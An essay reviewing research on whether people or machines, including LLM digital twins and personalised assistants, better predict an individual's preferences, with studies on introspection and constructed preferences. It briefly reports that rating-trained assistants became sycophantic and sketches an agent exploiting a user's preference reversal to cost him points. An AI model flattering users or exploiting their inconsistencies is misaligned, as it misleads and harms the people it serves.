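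Epley and Dunning's result fits the New Jersey voters fairly well. About 66% said they would vote and 41.5% did, so their predictions were far too high overall, but those who said yes were still more likely to vote than those who said no (46% against 29%). The result may also fit the speed dates. The women tended to enjoy the dates more than they had expected. Another woman's report could have halved their average error either by correcting that general underestimate alone or by helping each woman predict which men she in particular would like.

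In the 2008 election, 84% of respondents said they were almost certain to vote, and 84% of respondents voted. The figures matched because about 1,200 people who had been almost certain to vote didn't, while about the same number who had been less sure did. (Also counting those who said they would "probably" vote raises the prediction to 93%, which is too high.) Respondents' answers were a poor guide to which of them would vote, and their voting records were a better one.

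The film guesses depart from the pattern in the other direction. Members were good at telling films they would like from films they wouldn't, and their guesses were also right about the level, to within 0.02 stars on average. MovieLens's predictions were half a star too high. Perhaps members got the level right because people have less reason to flatter themselves about films than about whether they will vote or give to charity.

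The distinction explains some of the conflict, but not who will be better at telling cases apart. That seems to depend on how much relevant information the machine has.

### Where each forecaster has the advantage

In the film study, the members' lead over the machines was largest where there was the least rating data. For the third of films with the fewest earlier ratings, members' guesses had a correlation of 0.65 with their later ratings, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorization. The members' lead also tended to be larger in genres they seldom watched. On films that members had rated years before and forgotten, the machines did as well as the members or slightly better. Those films were old and popular, and the members who had rated them were among the site's heaviest users, so the machines had plenty of data about both.

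A recommender with plenty of data can still predict poorly. MovieLens drew most of the films in the study from the hundred it ranked highest for each member. Within that shortlist, its predictions put a member's films in the right order only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A recommender can fairly easily separate films a person might like from ones she would hate, but it then has to choose among films that all look promising, and MovieLens's predictions for those were bunched closely together. The trained recommenders did better on the same shortlist, so at least some of the failure was specific to MovieLens.

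Romantic attraction has been even harder to predict. In 2017 the psychologists Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel applied machine learning to speed dating, using more than 100 measures of traits and preferences that people had reported beforehand. Their models could partly predict who would tend to like others and who would be popular, but not which particular people would be drawn to each other beyond those general tendencies. The daters didn't forecast their own attraction to each partner, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better than the models. The result suggests that people's stated general preferences may reveal little about how they will react to a particular person.

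A machine should therefore be most likely to outpredict a person on whether they will repeat something they have often done or skipped before, especially if one answer is more flattering than the other. A runner who wants to know whether she will go out on a wet Thursday in February should probably check her log of past Thursdays before considering her intentions. Other people's reports are a good guide to an experience that is new to her and that most people react to similarly, such as the first week after knee surgery. Her own forecast deserves more weight when she is predicting how much she will like a particular thing that she already knows something about and that few people like her have left a record of trying. If she is deciding between two well-known marathons and the machine has years of her race ratings, the film results give little reason to expect either her or the machine to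 predict better.

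## How well do language models predict one particular person?

Film recommenders mostly work from star ratings, and the Facebook study used Likes. A language model can use much richer material, such as a transcript of someone talking about their life for two hours, or their answers to hundreds of survey questions. Researchers build a digital twin of a person by putting this material into the model's prompt. They test the twin by asking it questions whose answers they left out of the prompt and comparing its answers with the person's own.

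Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which asked about their life story and their views on social issues and followed up on their answers. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. In the original analysis, which used GPT-4o, the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*.

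### What the percentage means

The 85% is the share of questions that the twins got right, divided by the participants' self-consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again. People don't always repeat their own answers, so it seems unfair to expect a twin to match every one.

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three rounds, on subjects from personality to financial literacy. They had GPT-4.1 mini predict each person's answers to 88 of the questions from that person's other answers. The 88 included classic experiments on biased reasoning and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. In a fourth round, they asked people the 88 questions again.

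The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, which the researchers reported as 87.7% of the human benchmark. That implies a benchmark of about 82%, which matches the 81.7% that people's second answers scored against their first.

However, random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the human benchmark, because the scoring gave partial credit. On a six-point scale, for example, an answer one step away from the person's own scored 80%. The twins covered only about 56% of the distance between random guessing and the human benchmark.

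As with the Facebook twins, random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. Park and colleagues report a harder baseline in a revised version of their paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-4o. The first column of figures below comes from the paper, and the other two are calculated from it.

| How the survey answers were predicted | Answers matched | As a share of self-consistency | Gap closed between commonest answer and self-consistency |
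|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model with the same data, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

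Someone who knew nothing about the people surveyed and gave the most common answer to every question would match them 75% as well as they match themselves, so a figure of 92% is further from complete knowledge of a person than it sounds. The interviews still clearly helped. A twin that had only a person's age, sex, race and similar facts did barely better than the most common answer, and adding the interview raised the figure by nine percentage points.

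Some of this improvement came from finding answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely resembled an interview question, but they estimate that the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. If a man mentions that he is a full-time student, the model can infer that he probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful, but they fall short of knowing what he wants. The twin's information about him also comes from his own self-report.

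(Several of the researchers have since co-founded or taken stakes in companies that simulate people with AI, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.)

### Can a twin beat the person's own earlier answer?

A twin could in principle score above 100%, so self-consistency is not a strict ceiling. To see why, suppose each person has a stable attitude to something, and each answer they give is this attitude plus noise, such as a passing mood or a misread question. Suppose also that the answers are scaled to have a variance of 1 across people, with 0.64 coming from the stable attitude and 0.36 from noise.

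If the noise is unrelated from one occasion to the next, two answers from the same person share only the stable attitude, so their correlation is 0.64. A machine that knew the stable attitude exactly would have a correlation of 0.80 with the next answer. The covariance between the attitude and the answer is 0.64, the attitude's standard deviation is 0.8 (the square root of 0.64), and the answer's is 1, which gives 0.64 ÷ (0.8 × 1) = 0.80. Dividing 0.80 by the person's self-consistency of 0.64 gives a score of 1.25, or 125%.

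The machine does better because the earlier answer contains noise that the machine's prediction doesn't. The same happens with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a woman, asked whether she'd rather work from home, would say yes on four days out of five. Her answers on two different days will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a machine that always predicts "yes" will match her 80% of the time.

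In this sense, a machine could measure someone's view more accurately than a single self-report does. The sense is fairly narrow, because the stable attitude is the average of what the person would say if asked many times. If she systematically misdescribes herself, the machine will predict the misdescription. She can also reduce the noise without a machine, by answering more than once. With the numbers above, the average of four separate answers would correlate at 0.75 with a fifth. Some of what the calculation treats as noise may also be real changes in what she wants. For example, if the woman wanted to go to the office on Tuesday because she was lonely, "no" was the right answer that day.

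The main twin studies have not found a machine that follows a person's stable attitude more closely than a single answer from that person does. In the example, that would require a correlation with the stable attitude above 0.80. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' participants had a retest correlation of 0.76, so a single answer should have a correlation of about 0.87 with the stable attitude. The best Claude twins, which had hours of material about each person, had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers, or 0.74 after a correction for noise in both. The corrected figure estimates how closely the twins follow the stable attitude, so it should be compared with 0.87 rather than with the retest correlation of 0.76. By this comparison, even one old answer was a better guide to a person's stable attitude than a twin was.

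Most assistants don't have a person's earlier answer to the same question. A twin may still be useful when nobody has asked the person yet, even if it predicts less accurately than an earlier answer would.

### Knowing the group and knowing the person

A twin's accuracy on survey questions comes partly from information about how people usually answer and partly from information about how this person differs from them. Wang, Hunt and colleagues describe a simple way to separate the two, which is to reassign all the twins' answers at random so that each person gets somebody else's twin. The group averages stay the same, but the predictions no longer contain any information about the particular person they are assigned to.

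*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Many of the studies had no obvious connection to the information in the prompts, so Wang and colleagues added one on a political topic, where knowing a person's party should help. Newer models and richer information improved some of the results, but not reliably enough to reduce the number of human participants a researcher would need.

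Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer models on the same dataset and got accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%, about the same as the original twins. For most questions, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was below 0.30, and for about half the tasks the correlations were no higher than random answers might produce. The twins did better at reproducing the pattern of one person's answers across several questions, but that is easier because people tend to give high answers to the same questions.

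Some of the twins' errors came from answering as a well-informed language model would. Toubia and colleagues asked people to imagine a flu with a 10% chance of killing them and a vaccine with a 5% chance of doing so. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did, so at least nine in ten of the people who refused it had a twin that accepted it. When the researchers asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. The people they were imitating can't have been right that often.

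The twin's answer to the vaccine question is no evidence of a particular user's considered preference, because the twin would have given the same answer for almost anybody. An assistant that made the vaccine error could easily mistake it for insight and conclude that the user "really" wants the vaccine, because accepting it halves the risk of death, and a user who thought it over might even agree.

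Park and colleagues found a better result for individuals on the General Social Survey. They first confirmed a finding from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) that a digital twin given only a person's demographics resembles a generic respondent more than the person. This twin agreed with a model with no information about the person on 75% of answers, and with the person on 61%. When the prompt included the person's interview and survey answers, agreement with the generic model fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%.

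These results seem to differ because the information in some prompts was more closely related to the question than in others. A person's answer to one survey question about religion or politics is a good predictor of their answer to another. Zhang and Ma likewise found that the twins predicted personality answers nearly as well from only the information most relevant to a person's personality as from all the information available.

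The economic games test this well because they involved real choices about money, such as how much to share with another player or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographics were off by 0.27, and guessing the sample's average for each game gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. So two hours of conversation and a long survey helped the model a good deal in predicting what people would say about politics and religion, but not in predicting how they would divide money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express, but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

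### Choosing between two lives

For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (April 2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues wrote 28 short biographies of imaginary people, covering their work, family, hobbies and death. They varied details such as income and age at death, showed Americans the biographies in pairs, and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

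GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. About two thousand people also saw one pair again four weeks later, and their two choices had a correlation of 0.49. Since people chose each of the two stories about equally often, these correlations convert easily into the share of choices that match:

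| Prediction of one person's choice | Choices matched |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4's choice | 66–68% |
| What most people truly prefer, if known perfectly | about 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 74% |
| What this person truly prefers, if known perfectly | about 85% |

The two rows about perfect knowledge come from the researchers' statistical model, in which people choose at random about 30% of the time and follow their true preference otherwise. By the same noise argument as before, a machine that always predicted a person's true preference would match the other 70% of choices and half of the random ones, or 85% in total. GPT-5.4 scored far below that.

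GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices without any information about them. Its predictions for two people who saw the same pair of stories differed only through randomness in its output, even if one was a single 25-year-old woman and the other a grandfather. Its success must therefore come from predicting what people in general prefer.

Predicting the most common choice can still be more accurate than relying on another person's choice, because other people have tastes of their own. Suppose 70% of people would choose a long life on a modest income over a short, rich one. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time, while a machine that always picks the long life will agree with 70% of people. The machine, like a poll, averages out the differences between people, much as the ideal machine in the earlier example averaged out the noise in one woman's answers.

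GPT-5.4 was good at predicting what people in general prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's true preference in about 92% of pairs when it reasoned before answering. It could not have read the survey results, which were unpublished at the time. When it answered immediately, its choices implied a trade-off between income and years of life that was statistically indistinguishable from people's.

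But the researchers say it would be wrong to conclude that language models know our preferences better than we do, since the models' choices are less noisy and may follow those of a typical American. Telling GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children didn't meaningfully improve its predictions, and neither did adding the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes to things like money, work and risk. The researchers suggest that models may not learn how people's characteristics relate to their preferences because much of the text they are trained on reveals little about who wrote it.

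Even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would have matched fewer of a person's choices than the person's own choices from four weeks earlier did. To do better than those earlier choices, a model would need information about how the person differs from most people.

### Assistants trained on one person's ratings

An assistant can also learn about a user from their ratings of its replies. In 2023, PRISM, whose dataset Chen and Zheng later reanalysed, collected such ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them to see whether models trained on their ratings would suit them better.

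Each person talked with four versions of a small language model, Llama 3.1, without knowing which was which. The first was the standard model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had the same kind of training but also learned a small set of numbers for each user, intended to capture what that user liked. The fourth was the standard model, or a larger one from the same family, with a description of the user in its prompt.

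When people saw one reply from each version to the same message, they chose as follows:

| Version of the model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained with individual ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, people rated the individually trained version 5.8 points higher than the standard model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled version 4.3 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like. Learning about the individual added about 1.5 points, a difference that was statistically detectable in the ratings but not when people ranked the four versions.

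Several limitations make the small difference hard to interpret. PRISM had only about 45 ratings per person, and they were two years old. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people who returned to the same topics may have got some personalisation from the pooled model. The prompted version may have done poorly largely because its replies were shorter, since people tended to choose longer ones. A stronger model would probably make better use of a description.

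People may also like replies in a short conversation that they would not endorse on reflection. Both versions trained on ratings were more sycophantic, meaning they flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and people rated such replies higher.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, values and written description of how an AI system should behave, and asked it to rank the four versions as that person. Across all participants, its rankings had a correlation of 0.98 or more with people's. It was much less accurate for individuals. It named the person's favourite version in 40.1% of trials when it read the conversations that person had actually had, and in 32.3% when it held the conversations itself. Guessing would get 25%.

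People's self-consistency in this experiment was 68.8%, measured by whether the version they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in the same trial. This is a different measure from the two-week retest, and people would probably agree with themselves less often if they judged the same conversations again weeks later. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and it favored the version listed first, a crude bias that newer simulators may avoid. When it held the conversations itself, it put the version listed first at the top in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in only 7.2%. The result shows that a simulated user can predict individuals badly while getting the group almost exactly right, but it doesn't set a limit on what better simulators could do.

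Over the two years, the share of people who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when they reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though 46.8% edited it, mostly in small ways. Agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same thing again unprompted. Still, this suggests that a general statement of what someone wants can remain useful for years, even though their answers to particular questions vary from one fortnight to the next.

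People also preferred to provide the information themselves. They rated how useful, comfortable and respectful of their autonomy they found different methods of personalisation. Acceptability, the average of these ratings, was 74.2 out of 100 for methods that rely on explicit input, such as stated preferences and ratings of replies, and 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics, chat history or a psychological profile. Chat history scored in the middle because people thought it would be useful but felt that it gave them less control.

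## How far can people report what they want and why?

People in the PRISM-X experiment preferred assistants that rely on what users tell them. Such assistants work well only if users can describe their preferences accurately. People often describe both what they want and why they want it. A customer who says "I'd like the blue kettle, because it pours better" could be right that she wants the kettle but wrong about what made her want it. Psychologists have collected many examples of people explaining their choices wrongly, but most of the experiments did not test whether people know what they want.

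### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, interviewers who claimed to be running a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

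The interviewers then asked people why they had chosen that pair, and nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position had an effect, but suggested that shoppers may be in the habit of holding off on the early items until they have looked around.

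A shopper who said the right-hand pair had a finer knit would have been confabulating, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the choice. People also made the opposite mistake of crediting things that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the impact.

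Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked why they did something consider which causes would be plausible and report one of those, rather than finding the answer by looking inward. If so, an outsider with the same general ideas about people should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. They had participants read a portfolio about a woman, judge her in four respects, and say how much each of five factors, such as her looks, had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw the portfolio, guessed how such factors would influence someone's judgements.

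For judgements of the woman's intelligence, participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the factors' real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much participants liked her and how sympathetic and flexible they thought she would be, the correlations for their reports ranged from -0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders were about equally inaccurate. But each correlation rests on only five averages, one per factor, so participants could have had a fair amount of insight even where the correlations were low. Averages also can't show whether an individual participant knew that, unlike most people, they didn't care about looks.

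If explanations come from shared ideas about what is plausible, a language model should be good at producing them, since it has learned from vast amounts of text in which people explain themselves. An assistant might guess that the customer chose the blue kettle for its spout, and she might say the same. Their agreement would be weak evidence for the explanation, because both could be repeating what people usually say about kettles.

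### What the shoppers could have known

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, in which case a shopper could have been right that something else mattered more.

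A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused a mental process with its psychological causes. Suppose a shopper runs each pair of stockings through her fingers and decides that the last feels softest. She may describe this comparison correctly. But she couldn't have noticed by attending to her thoughts that the last pair had an advantage because it came last, any more than she could notice that she is irritable because she slept badly. An experimenter can discover the effect of the order only by comparing many shoppers.

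This reply preserves much of introspection, but not people's explanations of their choices, which an assistant might most like to use. If the shopper says she picked the pair for its softness, a shopkeeper who stocks softer stockings on her advice will have learned nothing about what determined her choice.

Choice-blindness experiments seem to go further, because in them people explain a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) introduced the method in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. A participant picks one of two photographs. The experimenter uses a card trick to hand over the other one, then asks why the participant chose it. People often miss the swap and explain why they picked the photograph they had rejected. Some of their reasons must be invented, since they mention features that only the rejected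 photograph has.

Missing the swap could also mean that the person found the two photographs about equally appealing, or didn't expect an experimenter to cheat. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the card trick but first guided some participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. These participants detected the swap more often. Researchers who ask only a quick "why did you pick that one?" may therefore underestimate what people can report. However, noticing a swap takes only a good memory of what one chose, and the guided questions may have strengthened that memory without giving people more insight into their reasons.

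### When people do know what mattered

A better test of insight estimates how much each consideration influenced someone's choices and compares this with what the person says. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) did this in five studies with 1,144 people. In the first studies, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, allowing for shortcuts that many people use, such as looking at only one attribute.

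The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It averaged 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they only had to name it to be accurate. Excluding people who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were much less accurate about which shortcuts they had used.

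These results are at the high end of what others have found. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives a typical correlation of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights measured in different ways, such as from reports and from choices.

Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each of them all of one participant's choices, and paid them for accurately estimating that person's weights and shortcuts. The participants were more accurate about themselves than the observers were. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this very test, arguing that a correct report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's. By their own standard, then, people have some insight into these choices. (The study doesn't show whether people know their weights better than a computer does, because a computer's estimates served as the correct answers.)

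The stockings and the homes probably produced different results because size and traffic were on the screen and are obvious reasons to choose a home, while nobody thinks of a stocking's position as a reason to prefer it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and plausible. A renter can probably report that she cared about traffic, but not that its place at the top of the list made her care about it more.

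### Urgent emails and difficult emails

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether people can say when they want an AI system's help with writing. The researchers asked 50 people who regularly deal with email at work to imagine being a project manager at a large technology company. Each participant saw 15 pairs of situations that called for an email and chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI system write a draft, for 750 comparisons in all. The situations varied in urgency, the effort needed to write the email, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine.

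Effort was the best predictor of which emails people wanted help with, with a correlation of 0.60 across the 16 situations. Urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when people ranked the four factors afterwards, urgency came first. The researchers then wrote simple scoring rules that gave each factor a weight, and counted how many of the 750 choices each rule got right:

| Method of prediction | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted |
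|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commoner answer | – | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Weights based on people's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Machine-learning model | learned | learned | learned | learned | 60.5% |
| Weights based on people's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The table in Lai and colleagues' paper supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that stated preferences "actively mislead optimization" or their description of the result as a "complete preference inversion". Out of 750 comparisons, the rule based on choices got 27 more right than the rule based on rankings, but the researchers had taken its weights from those same comparisons. The machine-learning model, which they tested on choices it had not learned from, beat the rankings by 2.8 points. The rankings did 1.2 points worse than equal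 weights, but better than always guessing the more common answer.

Urgency and effort were nearly tied, so the rankings were not really inverted either. The average rank was 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, where 1 is the most important. If three people who had ranked urgency directly above effort had swapped them, the two would have tied. Among people comfortable with AI, effort was slightly ahead, at 2.05 against 2.08. The inversion was clearest among those uncomfortable with it, all of whom ranked urgency first. The researchers turned this near-tie into weights of 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, which made people sound surer about urgency than they were. They also applied the same weights to everybody, so the rule could contradict what a particular person had said.

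The survey question was also flawed because it didn't mention AI. It asked people to rank the factors by how important they were to an email being "worth drafting", so someone could sensibly rank urgency first and still prefer AI help with difficult emails.

The explanations people gave in their own words support the same conclusion as the rankings, but less strongly than they first seem to. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after a choice, and in 66% of their accounts at the end. Lai and colleagues see this as a sign that people rebuild their reasons from memory, and that stressful, urgent emails are easier to recall. But the later accounts also covered more themes, 2.8 on average instead of 1.0. If mentions of every theme had risen in proportion, urgency would have reached about 56% anyway.

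The study provides decent evidence that urgency matters less to these choices than people think. An email program that offered help whenever a deadline was near would probably interrupt at the wrong moments. But the study's only measure of behaviour was which of two emails people said they would like help with. Nobody wrote an email or used a draft. The evidence that people were partly wrong about what their wants depended on therefore comes from their own reports of what they wanted in each case.

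### General priorities and concrete requests

The email study had only four factors, and the researchers controlled all of them. Real AI responses differ in many more ways, so it is harder to know whether a person's stated priorities match what they like. As mentioned earlier, Chen, Zheng and Zhu reanalysed the PRISM data and found that people's priorities among attributes such as factuality and creativity matched their scores for responses only when the researchers measured the attributes in a certain way.

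They first measured the attributes from the text. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words, assuming that a factual response contains many figures and names. They then tested whether people who prioritised an attribute one standard deviation more gave more credit for it. The extra credit averaged 0.00 points on a 100-point scale across the seven attributes. When they instead measured the attributes using other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response, the extra credit was 0.85 points. With a combination of text features chosen to predict what people perceived, it was 0.33 points.

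This could be because opinions averaged over many people are steadier than a word count, or because some models are better at everything. To check the second possibility, Chen, Zheng and Zhu paired each priority with opinions about the wrong attribute, such as people's interest in creativity with a model's reputation for safety, and the extra credit disappeared. So people who said they cared about an attribute tended to favour models with a reputation for that attribute in particular.

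The text measures were part of the problem. The count of numbers and names had almost no relation to how factual people found a response. People found longer responses more factual. Length also had the strongest link to their scores of any feature, at 5.6 points per standard deviation, but the survey had no question about it.

People did mention length when they could write freely. Those who asked for shorter answers in their comments on some conversations favored long answers less in others, even when the comments came first. This difference didn't show in how they weighed their general priorities against one another. The software that searched for such requests missed most of them and sometimes flagged other comments by mistake, so the real link could be stronger or weaker. But it makes sense that an assistant could learn more about the length someone wants from "please keep it shorter"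 than from "I value helpfulness".

None of this personal information helped much in predicting which of two responses a person would score higher. A model with no information about the individual got 65.8% of new pairs right. Adding personal information improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra pair in 770. A better model of what people in general like, without personal information, improved it by 1.11 points, or about one extra pair in 90.

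Information from people's past scores helped no more than their written comments did, so this result doesn't support watching people instead of asking them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found stable differences between people, especially in how much they liked long answers, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure one person's tastes well. The responses also came from 2023 models and were limited in length. A modern assistant with years of someone's messages might gain much more from personal information, whether from requests or ratings.

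### Agreeing with a description of oneself

If an assistant describes a user and asks her whether the description is right, her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can accept descriptions that suit almost anybody. The psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what each believed to be a personal character sketch, and they rated it as very accurate, although they had all received the same one. Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect after the showman P. T. Barnum. It works with statements such as "You enjoy company, but sometimes you need time to yourself."

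The more often a user would agree with a wrong description of herself, the less her agreement shows that a description is right. Suppose an assistant's description has a 50% chance of being right, and the user would agree with a right description 80% of the time and a wrong but pleasant one 70% of the time. If she agrees, the chance that the description is right rises only to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.70), or about 53%. If she would accept a wrong description only 10% of the time, her agreement would raise the chance to about 89%.

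Language models are well suited to producing the first sort of description. They write fluently, they can mix in a few true details from earlier conversations, and their training on people's ratings rewards flattery. The user may also assume that a system with access to so many of her messages has evidence for what it tells her. Because of choice blindness, if an assistant wrongly tells her, "You preferred the second draft last time", she may accept this and supply a reason, which the assistant could then store as a fact about her taste.

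In a harder test, the assistant's developers could show her its description of her among four written for other users, all unlabelled, and ask her to pick her own. She would be right one time in five by guessing, and no more often if the descriptions were vague and flattering. Specific claims are also easier to reject. Her next booking could show that "You would rather pay £60 more than change planes" is wrong, while hardly anything could disprove "You value your time".

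### Mistaken reasons and real wants

The evidence is strongest against people's explanations of their own choices when the real influence is hard to notice or seems silly, as with the stockings. It is also fairly strong against general rankings, such as "urgency matters most to me", which leave out the particular case. People are much better at reporting how much weight they gave to considerations they were deliberately comparing. None of these experiments shows that someone who says "I'd like help with this email" is wrong about wanting help.

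Nisbett and Wilson distinguished the content of a person's mind from the processes that produce it. They wrote that people know their own sensations directly and know more about their emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do. But they also reported some experiments in which people's behaviour did not match their self-reports. In one, false feedback about their heartbeats led people with a fear of snakes to go closer to a boa constrictor, but they didn't report being any less afraid. They may have become less afraid without noticing, or they may have been just as afraid but a little braver.

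Memories of earlier attitudes are a weaker kind of self-report. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write the essays changed their minds, but when asked what they had thought a week before, they reported their new opinion. An assistant with a record of a conversation from that week would have known their earlier opinion, but it would have been wrong about their current one if it had relied on that record.

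Finding a mistake in someone's reason therefore doesn't show whether the want is mistaken too. Suppose the traveller asks for an aisle seat "for the legroom", and the assistant can see that every seat in the row has the same legroom. His explanation is consistent with two possibilities. He may want the aisle because of his sore knee and have given the first sensible reason that came to mind, in which case he will still want it when he learns about the legroom. Or he may have asked for it only because he believed it had more room, and will be happy with the window once he knows it doesn't.

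## Is there always a settled preference to know?

Both explanations of the traveller's request assume that he wanted something before he spoke, either the aisle or legroom. But people may sometimes have no such prior want. A constructed preference is formed while a person answers a question, so it depends on how the question is worded. If the traveller's preference is constructed, there may not yet be a preference for either him or the assistant to know better.

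### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic had 261 male students choose one bet from each of several pairs and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair gave a better chance of winning, and the other offered a bigger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

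In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student discusses his answers about these two bets. The average results are calculated from the odds.

| | Safer bet | Riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 35 in 36, to win 400 points | 11 in 36, to win 1,600 points |
| Chance of losing | 1 in 36, to lose 100 points | 25 in 36, to lose 150 points |
| Average result | +386 points | +385 points |
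| Times he chose it | 3 | 0 |
| His three bids | 400, 400, 400 | 500, 650, 550 |

Random error doesn't explain these answers well, because he always chose the safer bet but bid more for the riskier one. He said "Yeah" when Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for everything else, so the prize of 1,600 points strongly influences the price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize matters less. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* repeated the work in Las Vegas and found the same reversals, including for bets that lose money on average.

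An AI agent that took all the student's answers at face value could lose him a lot of points. Suppose he holds the riskier bet. The agent swaps it for the safer one, which he always chooses, sells that for 400 points, and buys the riskier one back for 550. He ends up with the bet he started with and 150 fewer points.

An AI system with enough data on him could predict both his choices and his bids, and would have detected an inconsistency that he had apparently not noticed. Its predictions still wouldn't show which bet he preferred before anyone asked. Perhaps he did have a preference, and bidding distorted it more than choosing did. That would fit the explanation about starting points, but nothing in his answers shows that his choices were undistorted.

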